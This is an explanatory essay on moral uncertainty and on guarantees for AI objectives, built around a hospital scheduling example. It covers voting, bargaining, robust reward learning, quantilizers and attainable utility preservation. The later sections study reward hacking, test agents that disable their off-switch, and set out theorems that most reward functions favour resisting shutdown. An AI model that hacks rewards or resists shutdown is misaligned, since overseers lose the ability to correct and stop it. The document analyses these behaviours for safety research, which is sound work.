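A common objection is that the rule depends on how people count theories. Suppose the board splits its 0.45 credence in the priority theory equally between two versions, one about who is worst off today and the other about who is worst off over a lifetime. Each version now has 0.225, so treating as many patients as possible becomes the most likely theory, at 0.35. The board therefore switches from D to A, even though both versions of the priority theory rank D first.

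Gustafsson replies that the board can combine the rule with a principle for counting theories. Two theories count as one if the board is certain that it will never face a choice on which their recommendations differ. This answers the charge that the counting is arbitrary, but Gustafsson accepts that the board would still switch to A if the two versions' recommendations might differ on some future choice. Defenders of the rule answer the complaint that it ignores stakes by arguing that nobody can say one theory has higher stakes than another without comparing their units.

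But Gustafsson now rejects the rule he once defended, because of a problem that arises when people learn more about ethics. Suppose the board has equal credence in two theories and knows that a forthcoming paper will raise its credence in one of them to 60%, but doesn't know which one. After reading the paper, the board will choose between a bold plan and a safe one. The bold plan is worth 5 under the newly favoured theory and 1 under the other, and the safe plan is worth 4 under both.

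My Favourite Theory always selects the bold plan. If either theory is true, there is a 60% chance that the paper will favour it, so under each theory the expected values are:

always bold: 0.6·5 + 0.4·1 = 3.4
always safe: 4

The board therefore knows in advance that following its favourite theory will do worse, in expectation, according to both theories. The argument doesn't require comparing units of one theory with units of the other, so defenders can't dismiss it the way they dismiss the complaint about stakes.

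The example also counts against choosing the option most likely to be right, voting by rank, and rescaling each theory to the available options. When there are only two options and two theories that disagree, all these methods pick the option that the more credible theory prefers. The board could avoid the problem by choosing the safe plan before the paper appears and sticking to it. Gustafsson objects that this would mean ignoring new moral evidence and giving one moment special authority over later ones. His objection relies on Decision-Tree Separability, which defenders of incomplete preferences reject when they answer the money pump. They can reject it in this case too.

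If the premise holds, the board has to compare the theories. Gustafsson's example doesn't show how, and he still thinks such comparisons seem arbitrary. The example therefore presents a dilemma more than it supports expected choiceworthiness.

### Voting

Voting suits theories that rank options without measuring how much better one is than another. The board can give each theory a vote weighted by its credence. In the hospital case, A wins every pairwise vote, although the theory with the highest credence ranks it last. Pairwise voting also does not account for stakes, and it can produce a cycle, as in the earlier example of three rankings with a probability of one third each.

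MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord favour the Borda rule for theories of this kind, and are inclined to extend it to theories that only divide options into permitted and forbidden ones. Under each theory, a plan's Borda score is the number of plans it beats minus the number that beat it. The board weights these scores by its credences and adds them up:

A: 0.2·3 + 0.35·3 + 0.45·(−3) = 0.3
C: 0.2·1 + 0.35·(−1) + 0.45·1 = 0.3

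B and D both score −0.3, so A and C tie for first place. The Borda rule never produces a cycle within a fixed list of options, but the list affects the result. If the engineers add a copy of C that scores slightly worse on everything, C rises to 1.3 and A only to 0.4, which breaks the tie in favour of C. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also think voting is inappropriate for theories that come with meaningful numbers, because it discards those numbers.

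### The moral parliament

Bostrom (2009) sketched a different political model, which he described as a metaphor, not as literally correct. The decision-maker imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. Newberry and Ord develop the idea and suggest a voting procedure. The delegates bargain before the vote, believing that a lottery will decide the outcome and that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes, but the option with the most votes actually wins.

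In the hospital's parliament, 20 delegates represent years, 35 represent patients and 45 represent priority. If they all voted for their favourite plan, the lottery would give A a 55% chance and D a 45% chance, with an expected score of 59.5 on years and 45 on priority. If the 20 years delegates instead agree to vote for C in return for 25 priority delegates doing the same, A has 35 votes, C has 45 and D has 20. The expected score rises to 64 on years and 47 on priority, so both groups gain from the deal, and C wins because it has the most votes.

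The parliament doesn't need a common unit, and dividing a theory into several versions doesn't change how many delegates it has. It also resists fanaticism, because a theory with enormous stakes gets no extra votes. The delegates can still take account of stakes by conceding issues they consider minor in return for support on those they consider serious.

The model doesn't determine which deal the delegates will reach. This one lowers the patients delegates' expected score from 58.5 to 55.75, and they could make a rival offer. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that giving a full account may be about as hard as finding the ideal form of government. They also concede that the parliament can make cyclical choices. If it takes decisions one at a time, it may miss a trade that spans two decisions and that every theory would favour. Settling every decision in one grand bargain would avoid this, but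 nobody could work out the result.

Despite these gaps, the model is useful for comparing the other rules. My Favourite Theory is a parliament in which the largest party decides everything. Expected choiceworthiness is a parliament in which delegates score each option and the highest total wins, with no deals or strategic voting. The dispute about how to compare theories then becomes a dispute about what range of scores each delegate may use.

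### Bargaining with a formula

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt replace the imagined debate with a rule from bargaining theory, the Nash solution. In the notation used here:

choose π to maximise (U(π, r₁) − d₁)^p₁ × … × (U(π, rₙ) − dₙ)^pₙ

Here rᵢ is the score assigned by theory i, pᵢ is the credence in that theory, and dᵢ is the score if bargaining fails. The set d₁ to dₙ is called the disagreement point. Multiplying one theory's scores by ten multiplies the result for every plan by the same factor, so the choice doesn't change. Splitting a theory into two identical copies also has no effect, because their exponents add to the original exponent.

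Suppose the disagreement point is the lowest score on each objective: 10 for years, 20 for patients and 0 for priority. A and D then score zero, because each leaves at least one theory with no gain. C scores 42.6 and B scores 41.3, so C wins if the board must pick one of the four plans.

Lotteries, which the rule normally allows, reveal an important weakness. A lottery with a 55% chance of A and a 45% chance of D scores 43.4, higher than C. As with the maximin lottery, the hospital would still end up with A or D, and neither is a compromise, even though the lottery's expected score is good under every theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make this point with a donor torn between fighting poverty and helping animals. Many people in that position would want to divide the money, but few would be just as happy to toss a coin and give it all to one cause.

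The disagreement point is another difficulty. When two companies negotiate, the facts usually determine what will happen if they don't agree. Moral theories don't negotiate, so the designer has to pick the disagreement point. It could represent the worst available scores, a random choice among the theories' top-ranked options, or doing nothing, and the result can depend on which one the designer picks.

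The most serious objection concerns how people divide up their decisions. Jenny has to decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people. She has equal credence in two theories, which score her four combinations as follows:

| Combination | Utilitarian theory | Common-sense theory |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, fund extinction work | 10 | −10 |
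| Let two die, fund extinction work | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help homeless people | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny treats the two decisions separately, the Nash rule requires a fair coin toss for each, which gives an expected score of 0 under both theories. If she treats them as one decision, the rule can select the second combination, which scores 9 under both. Every real decision is part of a larger one, so a rule that depends this heavily on where one decision ends and another begins is hard to use. Expected choiceworthiness doesn't have this problem when the two issues are separable under both theories and the designer has already settled how to compare the theories.

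In the 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was worse than at least one form of expected choiceworthiness, in which the designer equalises the spread of each theory's scores. The published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, calls it an open question which is better. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, examines another form of internal bargaining, in which an imagined agent for each theory controls a share of the person's resources proportional to the person's credence in that theory. This approach suits a charitable budget better than an indivisible choice, such as whether to carry out an operation.

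Researchers have also tried to build such compromises into learning systems. Ecoffet and Lehman's *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) introduced algorithms that balance reward functions with incomparable scales, and tested them on moral dilemmas that unfold over several decisions. It was an early link between the philosophical work and reinforcement learning. The algorithms require theories already expressed as reward functions, so the paper leaves open how to express a rule that forbids something outright.

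### Disagreement between people

Now suppose that nobody at the hospital is uncertain. Of 100 staff members, 20 are sure that years of life matter most, 35 that the number of patients treated does, and 45 that priority to the worst off does. Every rule that used the board's credences can use these proportions instead and will select the same plan. But the numbers now represent people, which affects what would justify the choice.

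A credence should follow the evidence. If a philosopher found a fatal flaw in the priority theory, an uncertain board should stop giving it weight. But if the 45 members of staff remained unconvinced, they would still have a claim to a fair say. The moral parliament's delegates also bargain under a false belief about how the vote will work, which would be wrong in a real parliament. And we can stipulate that imaginary delegates are honest, whereas real voters often have an incentive to misstate their preferences.

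The two problems are still connected. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord treat disagreement between thoughtful people as a reason to be less certain, so the staff's views should affect the board's credences. But a board that adjusted its credences and then followed them could still override most of its staff. Whether that is acceptable depends on the board's authority, which the board cannot calculate from its credences.

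Gabriel argues that even discovering the true moral theory would not solve the problem for AI. Following the philosopher John Rawls, he holds that evidence and argument would not persuade all reasonable people to accept it. Building the theory into a powerful system would impose it on those who rejected it. He adds that the parliamentary model doesn't remove this difficulty, since anyone who uses it must still justify the result to people with different credences. He instead considers three ways to find fair principles.

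One approach is to look for an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principle for different reasons. Gabriel's main candidate is human rights, which have support in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. Rights against being harmed have the widest support but leave many choices open; the hospital's four plans might all respect them. Rights to goods such as health care would give more guidance, but fewer people accept them.

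Shared wording can also hide disagreement. Gabriel discusses a survey of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found that the documents converged on principles such as transparency, fairness and privacy but differed greatly in how they interpreted them. Companies had written the largest share of the documents, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented.

A second way is to ask what people would choose behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, where they know neither their own moral beliefs nor their place in society. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe and would probably want opportunities for human control. He suggests more tentatively that they might also oppose large gaps between those who benefit and those who lose out. A strong version of that principle would require the greatest benefit for the worst off, which would favour plan D. This last step is less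 secure than the others, because someone who didn't know which patient they would be might prefer A, which treats many more people.

The remaining way is to combine people's actual views, either by adding up their preferences or by having them deliberate and vote. Adding up preferences is difficult because they are often inconsistent, and theorems in social choice theory show that every method of combining rankings violates some condition that seems mild. Gabriel sees more promise in voting on a system's basic principles, since people may regard a rule as legitimate if they had a say in it. But the same theorems apply to votes, and someone has to decide who can vote. He also warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, because past societies accepted serious injustices. Even a fair procedure therefore has to allow for most people being wrong.

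### Training for the group that does worst

The same problem arises in practice when developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they collect people's judgments of a model's answers, fit a reward model to those judgments, and train the language model to score well on it. If a single reward model is fitted to everyone's judgments, a large group's can outweigh a small group's.

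*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) presents a theoretical argument about the limits of aligning a model with diverse preferences, and a method that applies maximin to groups of people, each with its own reward function. In a small experiment, a majority preferred text with a positive tone and a minority preferred short text. The trained model wrote short, highly positive sentences, which satisfied both groups. The paper also reports larger-scale tests.

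The small experiment is a favourable case, because a sentence can easily be both cheerful and short. In the hospital, helping one group often means doing less for another. Maximin would select plan B, which is nobody's favourite, and would still do so if 98 of the 100 staff cared only about years of life and one person held each of the other two views. Some people would regard that as proper protection for minorities, and others would think it gives two people too much power. Maximin always needs comparable scores, and here the developers must also decide which groups to recognise. If they merged the two smaller groups and averaged their scores, the lowest scores would be 45 for A, 51 for B, 52.5 for C and 10 for D, and the choice would change from B to C.

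## When a guarantee for every objective covers the intended one

Plan B scores at least 50 on all three of the hospital's objectives. If one of the three is the intended objective, plan B scores at least 50 on it, and the board can know this without knowing which one it is. In general:

U(π, r) ≥ b for every r in the family
the intended objective r* is in the family
therefore U(π, r*) ≥ b

The same reasoning applies to regret bounds and to any other bound that holds for every member of the family. Mathematics can establish that such a bound holds throughout the family. The membership assumption, that the family contains r*, is a claim about what the designers want, so no theorem about the family can prove it.

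The assumption is slightly weaker than it looks, because these bounds also cover every weighted average of the members. No weighted average of plan B's three scores is below 50. Any rival plan beats plan C by at most 45 points on each objective, so it also beats C by at most 45 on any weighted average of them. The board can therefore use either bound without deciding whether the right objective is one of the three or a weighted average of them. But the intended objective might also include staff exhaustion, and plan B's three scores would not show whether it keeps the surgeons working every night.

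### Matching an expert's results

Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng used this kind of inference in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). A system watches an expert and tries to do as well as the expert by a reward function that it doesn't know. The family contains every weighted sum of some known features, such as the number of operations of each type, with a limit on the size of the weights. A policy's feature counts are the expected totals of each feature, with later steps discounted. If μ₁(π) to μₙ(π) are these counts and w₁ to wₙ are the weights, the policy's return is:

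U(π, w) = w₁·μ₁(π) + … + wₙ·μₙ(π)

Two policies with the same counts have the same return, whatever the weights. If the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, the returns of two policies differ by no more than the largest gap between their counts. Suppose the head scheduler averages 10 heart operations and 20 hip replacements a week, and a program averages 9.8 and 20.1. The largest gap is 0.2, so the program's weekly return is within 0.2 of hers for every set of weights in the family.

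A program that imitates a person never has to work out what she values. Lazzati and Metelli point out that many imitation methods can be understood as protection against the worst reward function in a family. But the program also copies her mistakes.

The membership assumption here is that the list of features covers everything the intended objective depends on. If the scheduler also gives frightened patients an early slot, and no feature records this, the program can match every feature count and still leave those patients waiting.

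### Measuring what the evidence leaves open

Lazzati and Metelli extend the inference to any use of a learned reward function. The engineers might want to plan for a second hospital, for example, or estimate how much better one policy is than another. Each task has a set of possible answers x and a loss ℓ(r, x), which measures how bad the answer x would be if r were the true reward function. If the feasible set F contains the true function r*, then:

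ℓ(r*, x) ≤ the largest value of ℓ(r, x) over all r in F

Lazzati and Metelli choose the answer that makes the right-hand side as small as possible. When the loss is regret, this is the minimax regret rule. They call the resulting value the uninformativeness of the evidence for the task. It is the largest loss the engineers could suffer after choosing as cautiously as possible. If it is too large, the engineers have to collect more evidence or accept a weaker kind of guarantee.

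The head scheduler's two bookings cut the engineers' 27 reward functions to 14 and then to 10, and they show why the measure depends on the task. Suppose the engineers now want to estimate how many more points one operation is worth than another. Their best estimate is the midpoint of the possible range, and the uninformativeness is half the range's width.

| Difference to estimate | Range after Monday | Largest error | Range after Tuesday | Largest error |
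|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart minus hip | 0 to 2 | 1 | 0 to 2 | 1 |
| Hip minus cataract | −2 to 2 | 2 | 0 to 2 | 1 |

Tuesday's booking removed four functions, which halved the possible error for the hip and cataract comparison but left it unchanged for the heart and hip comparison.

Most existing methods instead pick an arbitrary function from the feasible set and treat it as the true one. An engineer who picked the function that gives heart operations and hip replacements 2 points each would estimate their difference as zero, and could be wrong by 2 instead of 1. Lazzati and Metelli also show that when the task is to produce a reward function, the safest choice may lie outside the feasible set. If the only candidates valued an operation at 0 or 2, valuing it at 1 would limit the error to 1.

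All of this assumes the evidence is sound. Suppose the scheduler made a mistake on Tuesday, and a cataract operation is actually worth 2 points and a hip replacement 0. The engineers estimate the hip replacement's lead as 1 and calculate that this estimate is off by at most 1. The true lead is −2, so the estimate is off by 3. The engineers cannot detect this from their calculation, because it starts from a feasible set that already excludes the true values.

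### The price of a wider family

Widening the family makes it more likely to contain the intended objective, but it can also weaken the guarantee, because each added objective can only lower the worst case or leave it unchanged. If the family contains a reward function and its negation, no policy is guaranteed to improve on a reference policy, such as the hospital's current schedule.

The proof takes a few lines. Let R give a reward between 0 and 1 at every step, and suppose the family also contains 1 − R. If every policy runs for the same number of steps, a constant reward of 1 gives every policy the same return, C. Therefore:

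U(π, 1 − R) = C − U(π, R)

Write π₀ for the reference policy. Subtracting its return from both sides gives:

U(π, 1 − R) − U(π₀, 1 − R) = −[U(π, R) − U(π₀, R)]

Any gain under R is an equal loss under 1 − R, so the smaller of the two gains is never above zero. A policy can therefore guarantee only that it does no worse than the reference. The same limit applies to Abbeel and Ng's family, which includes the negative of every weight vector in it, so their method can guarantee to match the expert but not to do better.

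Regret behaves similarly. A policy's regrets under R and 1 − R add up to the gap between the highest and lowest returns that any policy can get under R. Every policy therefore has a regret of at least half that gap under at least one of the two objectives.

To guarantee an improvement, a family must therefore not contain both an objective and its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann's result about reversed signs showed that behaviour alone cannot rule out opposites, so an assumption is also needed. The more objectives the assumption excludes, the stronger the guarantee, but the greater the risk of excluding the intended objective.

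### Reward functions that correlate with a proxy

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* excludes opposites by assuming that the true reward correlates positively with the proxy. It builds on a framework by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues (2025), in which the designers have a proxy and a reference policy. The designers weight each state-action pair by how often the reference policy produces it, and rescale the proxy to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The family contains every reward function whose correlation with the proxy, under the same weights, is r. The paper rescales these functions the same way, which doesn't affect how they rank policies.

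In this framework, a return is an average reward per step, with later steps counting for less. The reference policy's return is 0 under every member of the family, so any other policy's return is its gain over the reference. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy.

To find the worst case, split a member R of the family into two parts:

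R = r·proxy + √(1 − r²)·Z

A policy that scores well on the proxy also scores well on the first part. Z has an average of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and no correlation with the proxy, but is otherwise unrestricted. In the worst case, Z is low for whatever the policy does more often than the reference and high for whatever the policy does less often, so the possible harm depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference.

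The paper measures this distance by the chi-squared divergence, χ². For each combination of state and action, divide the policy's frequency by the reference policy's, subtract 1 and square the result. χ² is the average of these squares, weighted by the reference policy's frequencies. If g is the policy's return under the proxy, the paper's first theorem gives:

true gain over the reference ≥ r·g − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − g²)

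Subtracting g² removes the part of the change that the proxy accounts for, and only the rest can be turned against the designers.

Suppose the hospital's current schedule divides its slots equally among heart operations, hip replacements, cataract operations and hernia repairs. The proxy reward is 1 for each heart operation or hip replacement and −1 for each cataract operation or hernia repair, and its correlation with the true reward is 0.6. The three policies below all have a proxy return of 1.

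| Policy | χ² | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% heart, 50% hip | 1 | 0.6 |
| About 68% heart, 32% hip | 1.25 | 0.2 |
| 100% heart | 3 | −0.53 |

For the policy in the middle row, the calculation is 0.6·1 − 0.8·√(1.25 − 1) = 0.2. The heart-only policy does worst because a reward function in the family could assign −0.53 to heart operations and 1.73 to hip replacements and still have a correlation of 0.6 with the proxy.

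A higher proxy return can come with a weaker guarantee. Suppose one type of operation makes up a ninth of another hospital's schedule and scores 2 on that hospital's proxy. A policy that performs only this type has a proxy return of 2 and a divergence of 8, so its guaranteed gain is 0.6·2 − 0.8·√(8 − 4) = −0.4. The policy isn't necessarily worse than the current schedule, but the correlation is too weak to rule that out.

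The theorem also requires that the policy take only actions that the reference policy sometimes takes in the same state, though it may take them more or less often. The correlation is an average over the reference policy's behaviour, so it places no limit on rewards for anything else. If the hospital has never used a certain experimental drug, a reward function can give the drug any value, however low, and still have a correlation of 0.6 with the proxy. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a program that prescribes the drug, even rarely. This is a serious restriction because capable systems are often valuable for their new behaviour.

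Underestimating r does less harm than overestimating it. As long as the proxy return is positive, the worst case improves as r rises, so a bound calculated for 0.6 still holds if the true correlation is 0.7. If the true correlation is only 0.3, the guarantee for the middle policy falls from 0.2 to about −0.18. The paper suggests estimating r from a sample of situations where the true reward is known and using the low end of the confidence interval, but this requires someone who can score those situations correctly.

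### The max-min method in five tests

Laidlaw and colleagues had already proposed a method called occupancy-regularised policy optimisation, or ORPO. With the proxy rescaled as above, ORPO looks for the policy that maximises:

g − √(1 − r²)·√χ²

The newer method, Max-Min, maximises the lower bound from the theorem instead. Both formulas identify the same policies as guaranteed to beat the reference, because each is positive exactly when g is greater than √(1 − r²)·√χ². They can still rank those policies differently. At r = 0.6, ORPO's formula gives 0.20 for a policy with g = 1 and χ² = 1 and a slightly higher 0.21 for one with g = 2 and χ² = 5, whereas Max-Min's gives 0.6 for the first and 0.4 for the second.

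The paper compared the methods in five simulated tasks with flawed proxies. The table gives the average true return, where higher is better.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Reference | ORPO | Max-Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging motorway traffic | Speed replaces commuting time | −1,004 | −666 | −750 |
| Pandemic restrictions | Leaves out political cost | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | Patient's costs replace health risk | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 |
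| Watering tomatoes | Large bonus for standing at the sprinkler | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 |
| Training a language model | Small reward model replaces a larger one | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 |

Max-Min beat the reference policy in every task. ORPO did so in four, and its pandemic policy was a case of reward hacking. ORPO had the higher true return in three tasks, but it had the advantage of a penalty tuned using the true reward, which designers would not normally have. The researchers chose r for Max-Min by its worst-case score.

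They report that Max-Min also had better worst-case scores than ORPO in four of the tasks. On the tomato task, a version of ORPO with more accurate estimates of χ² did best in the situations that the reference policy visited, while Max-Min went outside those situations least.

But Max-Min's worst-case scores were poor. At the chosen values of r, they were about −268 for traffic, −63 for the pandemic, −1.7 for insulin and −1.4 for tomatoes, on a scale where the reference policy scores 0. The theorem therefore guaranteed no improvement in any of these tasks, and the improvements in the table are experimental findings. The training also failed to find the best policy by its own criterion, since copying the reference policy would have scored higher.

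The results depended heavily on r. On the tomato task, Max-Min's true return was 8.24 with r at 0.4 but only 0.13 at 0.1 and 0.16 at 0.7, both far below the reference policy's 5.96. A low r made the method too cautious, and a high r made it rely too much on the proxy. According to the paper, there is no principled way to choose r when it is unknown.

It is also impossible to calculate χ² exactly in a large problem. Both methods train a neural network to tell the policy's behaviour from the reference policy's and use its output to estimate the ratio of frequencies. In ORPO's original code, the network's error on the traffic task stayed near 1.4, the same as guessing. Longer training reduced the error to below 0.2. On the pandemic and insulin tasks, the network found no behaviour outside the reference policy's range, but according to the paper it may have missed some. A poor estimate could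 therefore hide a breach of the theorem's main condition.

The researchers also tried a narrower family for traffic and the pandemic, consisting of weighted sums of the proxy's features. The true returns improved to −675 for traffic and −9.9 for the pandemic. Yet the true rewards included commuting time and political cost, which were not among the proxies' features, so the designers would have had no grounds for assuming that the family contained the true reward. When the researchers tested the policies against the worst reward functions built from the true features, the narrower version lost much of its advantage, while the general version's performance hardly changed.

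### Limiting costs that nobody has described

A quantilizer, an idea that Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, also starts from a policy that people trust, but it requires no correlation between the proxy and the intended objective. It considers the options that the trusted policy might choose, ranks them by the proxy, and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. With q = 0.1, it picks from the best tenth. No option becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under the trusted policy. For any cost that is never negative, this gives:

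expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q)·(expected cost under the trusted policy)

An expected cost is a sum of probabilities multiplied by costs. The quantilizer multiplies each probability by at most 1/q, and no cost is negative, so the expected cost grows by at most a factor of 1/q.

Suppose one in 10,000 of the weekly plans that the hospital's human schedulers produce contains a hidden disaster that loses 1,000 points. The schedulers' expected loss is 0.1 points a week. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has an expected loss of at most 1 point a week, even if the proxy ranks the disastrous plans above all others. A program that always picked the plan with the highest proxy score could cause a disaster every week.

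The family here contains every non-negative cost function whose expected value under the trusted policy is below some limit. The designers don't have to write these functions down, so the bound covers harms that nobody has thought of. But they must believe that the trusted policy rarely causes such harms, and a record of safe schedules supports that belief only if someone would have noticed the harms.

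The protection limits how hard the system can optimise. As q approaches 1, the quantilizer copies the trusted policy, and as q approaches 0, the bound becomes useless. The bound limits only expected harm, so it doesn't guarantee any gain on the intended objective. It also weakens when the system quantilizes decisions one at a time. With q = 0.1, ten successive decisions could make some sequences 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the trusted policy. Quantilizing a complete weekly plan as a single choice keeps the factor at ten.

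### When the intended objective is close to a member

The intended objective need not belong to the family exactly. Suppose some member r′ gives every policy a return within e of its return under the intended objective r*. If the family guarantees that a policy's return is at least b, then:

U(π, r*) ≥ U(π, r′) − e ≥ b − e

A regret bound weakens by twice as much, because regret compares two returns and both can be wrong. Let δ be the regret bound, and let π* be the best policy under r*. Then:

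U(π*, r*) − U(π, r*) ≤ [U(π*, r′) + e] − [U(π, r′) − e] ≤ δ + 2e

Plan C's largest regret is 45, on patients treated. If the intended objective gives every plan a score within 3 points of its score in that column, C's regret could be as high as 51. This would happen if A scored 93 instead of 90 and C scored 42 instead of 45. A guaranteed gain over a reference policy can also shrink by up to 2e, for the same reason.

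The condition has to hold for every policy because nobody knows which policy π* is. It is not enough for two reward functions to agree about everything the hospital does now, because the best policy under one of them may do something entirely different. Small differences in reward also add up over time. If two reward functions never differ by more than 0.01 at any step, and γ is 0.99, their returns can differ by as much as 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1.

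### Reward models that share their errors

If the intended objective is neither in the family nor close to a member, the guarantee does not apply, although the policy may still do well. A discouraging example comes from language models, whose developers sometimes train several reward models and combine their scores cautiously, for instance by using the lowest. If one of these models were always right, the lowest score would never be too high.

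In practice, all the objectives in a family can be wrong in the same direction. Suppose three reward models give a long, confident answer 7, 8 and 9 points when it deserves 3. The lowest score is still 4 points too high, and the models' close agreement makes the error look like a reliable judgment. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because their members share errors. Adding more models of the same kind enlarges the family without bringing it much closer to the intended objective.

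The language-model test in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* is consistent with this. The ensemble method had the highest proxy score of the methods tested, −0.17, compared with −0.21 for Max-Min and −0.23 for ORPO. But it had the lowest true score of the three, 16.12, only slightly above the reference policy's 15.97. This was a single test with small models, so it doesn't show how well larger or more varied ensembles would do.

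### Protecting an objective that is not on the list

Attainable utility preservation has a better record outside its family. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, describes it as a way to limit a system's side effects when its designers have left something out of the reward. The system receives its ordinary reward, minus a penalty for changing its ability to achieve a set of other, auxiliary objectives:

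reward(s, a) − λ·[Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|] / scale

Qᵢ(s, a) is the best return the system could still get under auxiliary objective i after taking action a in state s. The penalty compares this with the best return it could still get after doing nothing. λ sets how much the penalty matters, and the scale keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary objectives. If a scheduling program sold the hospital's heart-lung machine to pay for more cataract operations, it would lose the ability to achieve many objectives and would receive a large penalty.

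The penalty also applies to gains in ability. A system that disables its off-switch keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, so a penalty only on losses would not discourage it from doing so.

If the intended objective were one of the auxiliary ones, a small penalty would guarantee a small change at that step in the system's ability to achieve it, because the sum would be at least as large as that change. Turner doesn't assume that the intended objective is included. In the first experiments, the auxiliary objectives were random numbers assigned to states, so they contained no information about what the designers wanted.

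These experiments used five small grid worlds, each with its own hazard. In one, the system could push a crate into a corner where it could never be retrieved, and in another it could disable its off-switch. The full method got the best possible outcome in all five, and an ordinary learning system did so in two. In the crate world, about five random auxiliary objectives were enough. Some variants failed. One that could not simulate the delayed effects of its actions disabled the off-switch, as did one that penalised only losses of ability.

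Turner then tested the method in SafeLife, a much larger game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. The system earned points for creating or removing certain cells, while a separate score measured its damage to green patterns that the reward ignored. With a single auxiliary objective, which a neural network produced from random exploration, the method caused from 28% to about 75% as much damage as an ordinary learning system across the four tasks. It also earned 11% more reward than that system in one task, but less in another.

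These results are evidence that the method can protect an objective its designers never specified, but they don't prove that it will. Turner hypothesizes that the best achievable returns under different reward functions tend to rise and fall together, so an action that ruins the prospects for one often ruins them for many. No theorem shows that this holds for the objective people intend. The researchers also chose the harms in the tests, and most were lasting changes to the environment that would interfere with many goals. But a program could ignore a patient's wish to be treated by a particular surgeon without much effect on its ability to do anything else.

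The hypothesis also leaves some results unexplained. In the grid worlds, adding auxiliary objectives reduced side effects. In SafeLife, one auxiliary objective worked well but four or eight worked poorly, and Turner leaves the reason as an open question.

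## What theorems about most objectives say about a particular one

A guarantee for every member of a family covers the intended objective whenever the family contains it, but a result for most members may not hold for the intended one. Plan A beats plan D on two of the hospital's three objectives, years of life and patients treated. But if the intended objective is the third, priority to the worst off, plan A scores 0 and plan D scores 100.

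The majority would matter if somebody had picked the intended objective at random from the three. Plan A would then have a two in three chance of being the better plan. In general:

P(the result holds for the actual objective) = sum of P(r is the actual objective), over every r for which the result holds

The probability that a result holds for the actual objective equals the share of the family for which it holds only if the selection process picks exceptions roughly in proportion to their number. Otherwise, the probability can be anything from 0 to 1. To apply a result about most objectives to a particular one, we therefore need to assume that the objective belongs to the family and have a reason to treat it as a typical draw.

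The best-known results of this kind are about power. Many AI safety researchers believe in instrumental convergence, the idea that some means, such as staying in operation or gaining resources, help with almost any end. Eckersley's conjectures about certainty and power are unproven, but *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves the narrower claim that, in many environments, most reward functions favour keeping options open and avoiding shutdown.

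### One end state against three

Suppose the hospital's scheduling program receives a shutdown command. If it complies, it stays off for good. If it blocks the command, it can settle permanently into one of three routines: heart operations, hip replacements or cataract operations. The program maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, and that average depends only on the state it ends up in.

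An observer who knows nothing about the rewards might model them as four independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Each end state is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so blocking the command is optimal with probability 3/4. With 1,000 routines instead of three, the probability would be 1,000/1,001.

Turner and colleagues start from one reward function and reassign its rewards to the states in every possible way, so that their result doesn't rely on independent draws. If the rewards are 10, 6, 3 and 1, there are 24 ways to assign them to the four end states. The 10 goes to "off" in six of these and to one of the routines in the other 18, so blocking is again best in three quarters of the assignments.

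The general proof works by swapping the rewards for "off" and the heart routine in any reward function under which complying is strictly best. The heart routine then has the highest reward, so blocking is strictly best. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so each one that favours complying has its own counterpart that favours blocking.

### What "most" means in the theorem

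The set of all distinct versions of a reward function is its orbit. "Most reward functions favour blocking" means that, for every reward function:

(number of versions in its orbit that strictly favour blocking) ≥ (number that strictly favour complying)

This definition is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most" because an even split satisfies it. The example also meets a further condition, which rules out the reverse claim that most reward functions favour complying. Ties don't count for either side. If a reward function gives 1 to three of the end states and 0 to the fourth, its orbit has four versions. Blocking is strictly better only in the version that gives "off" the 0. The other three are ties, so the orbit still counts as favouring blocking.

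Each version also counts once, no matter how likely anyone is to build it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that people may be more likely to specify some versions than others.

The theorem also covers probability distributions over reward functions, which can represent an observer's beliefs about the program. For any such beliefs, at least half of the permuted versions make blocking at least as likely to be optimal as complying. But the observer's actual beliefs may be among the exceptions. For example, someone who knows that the designers gave "off" the highest reward can confidently predict that the program will comply, and this prediction is consistent with the theorem.

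Whether the theorems apply also depends on the environment. When later rewards count for less, the theorem that covers any discount rate requires the larger branch to contain a step-by-step copy of the smaller one, which is rare. When only the long-run average reward matters, comparing where the branches can end is enough, so many more environments qualify. In Pac-Man, for example, being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while surviving keeps thousands of other end states within reach. Most reward functions therefore favour surviving, even though few resemble the game's own score.

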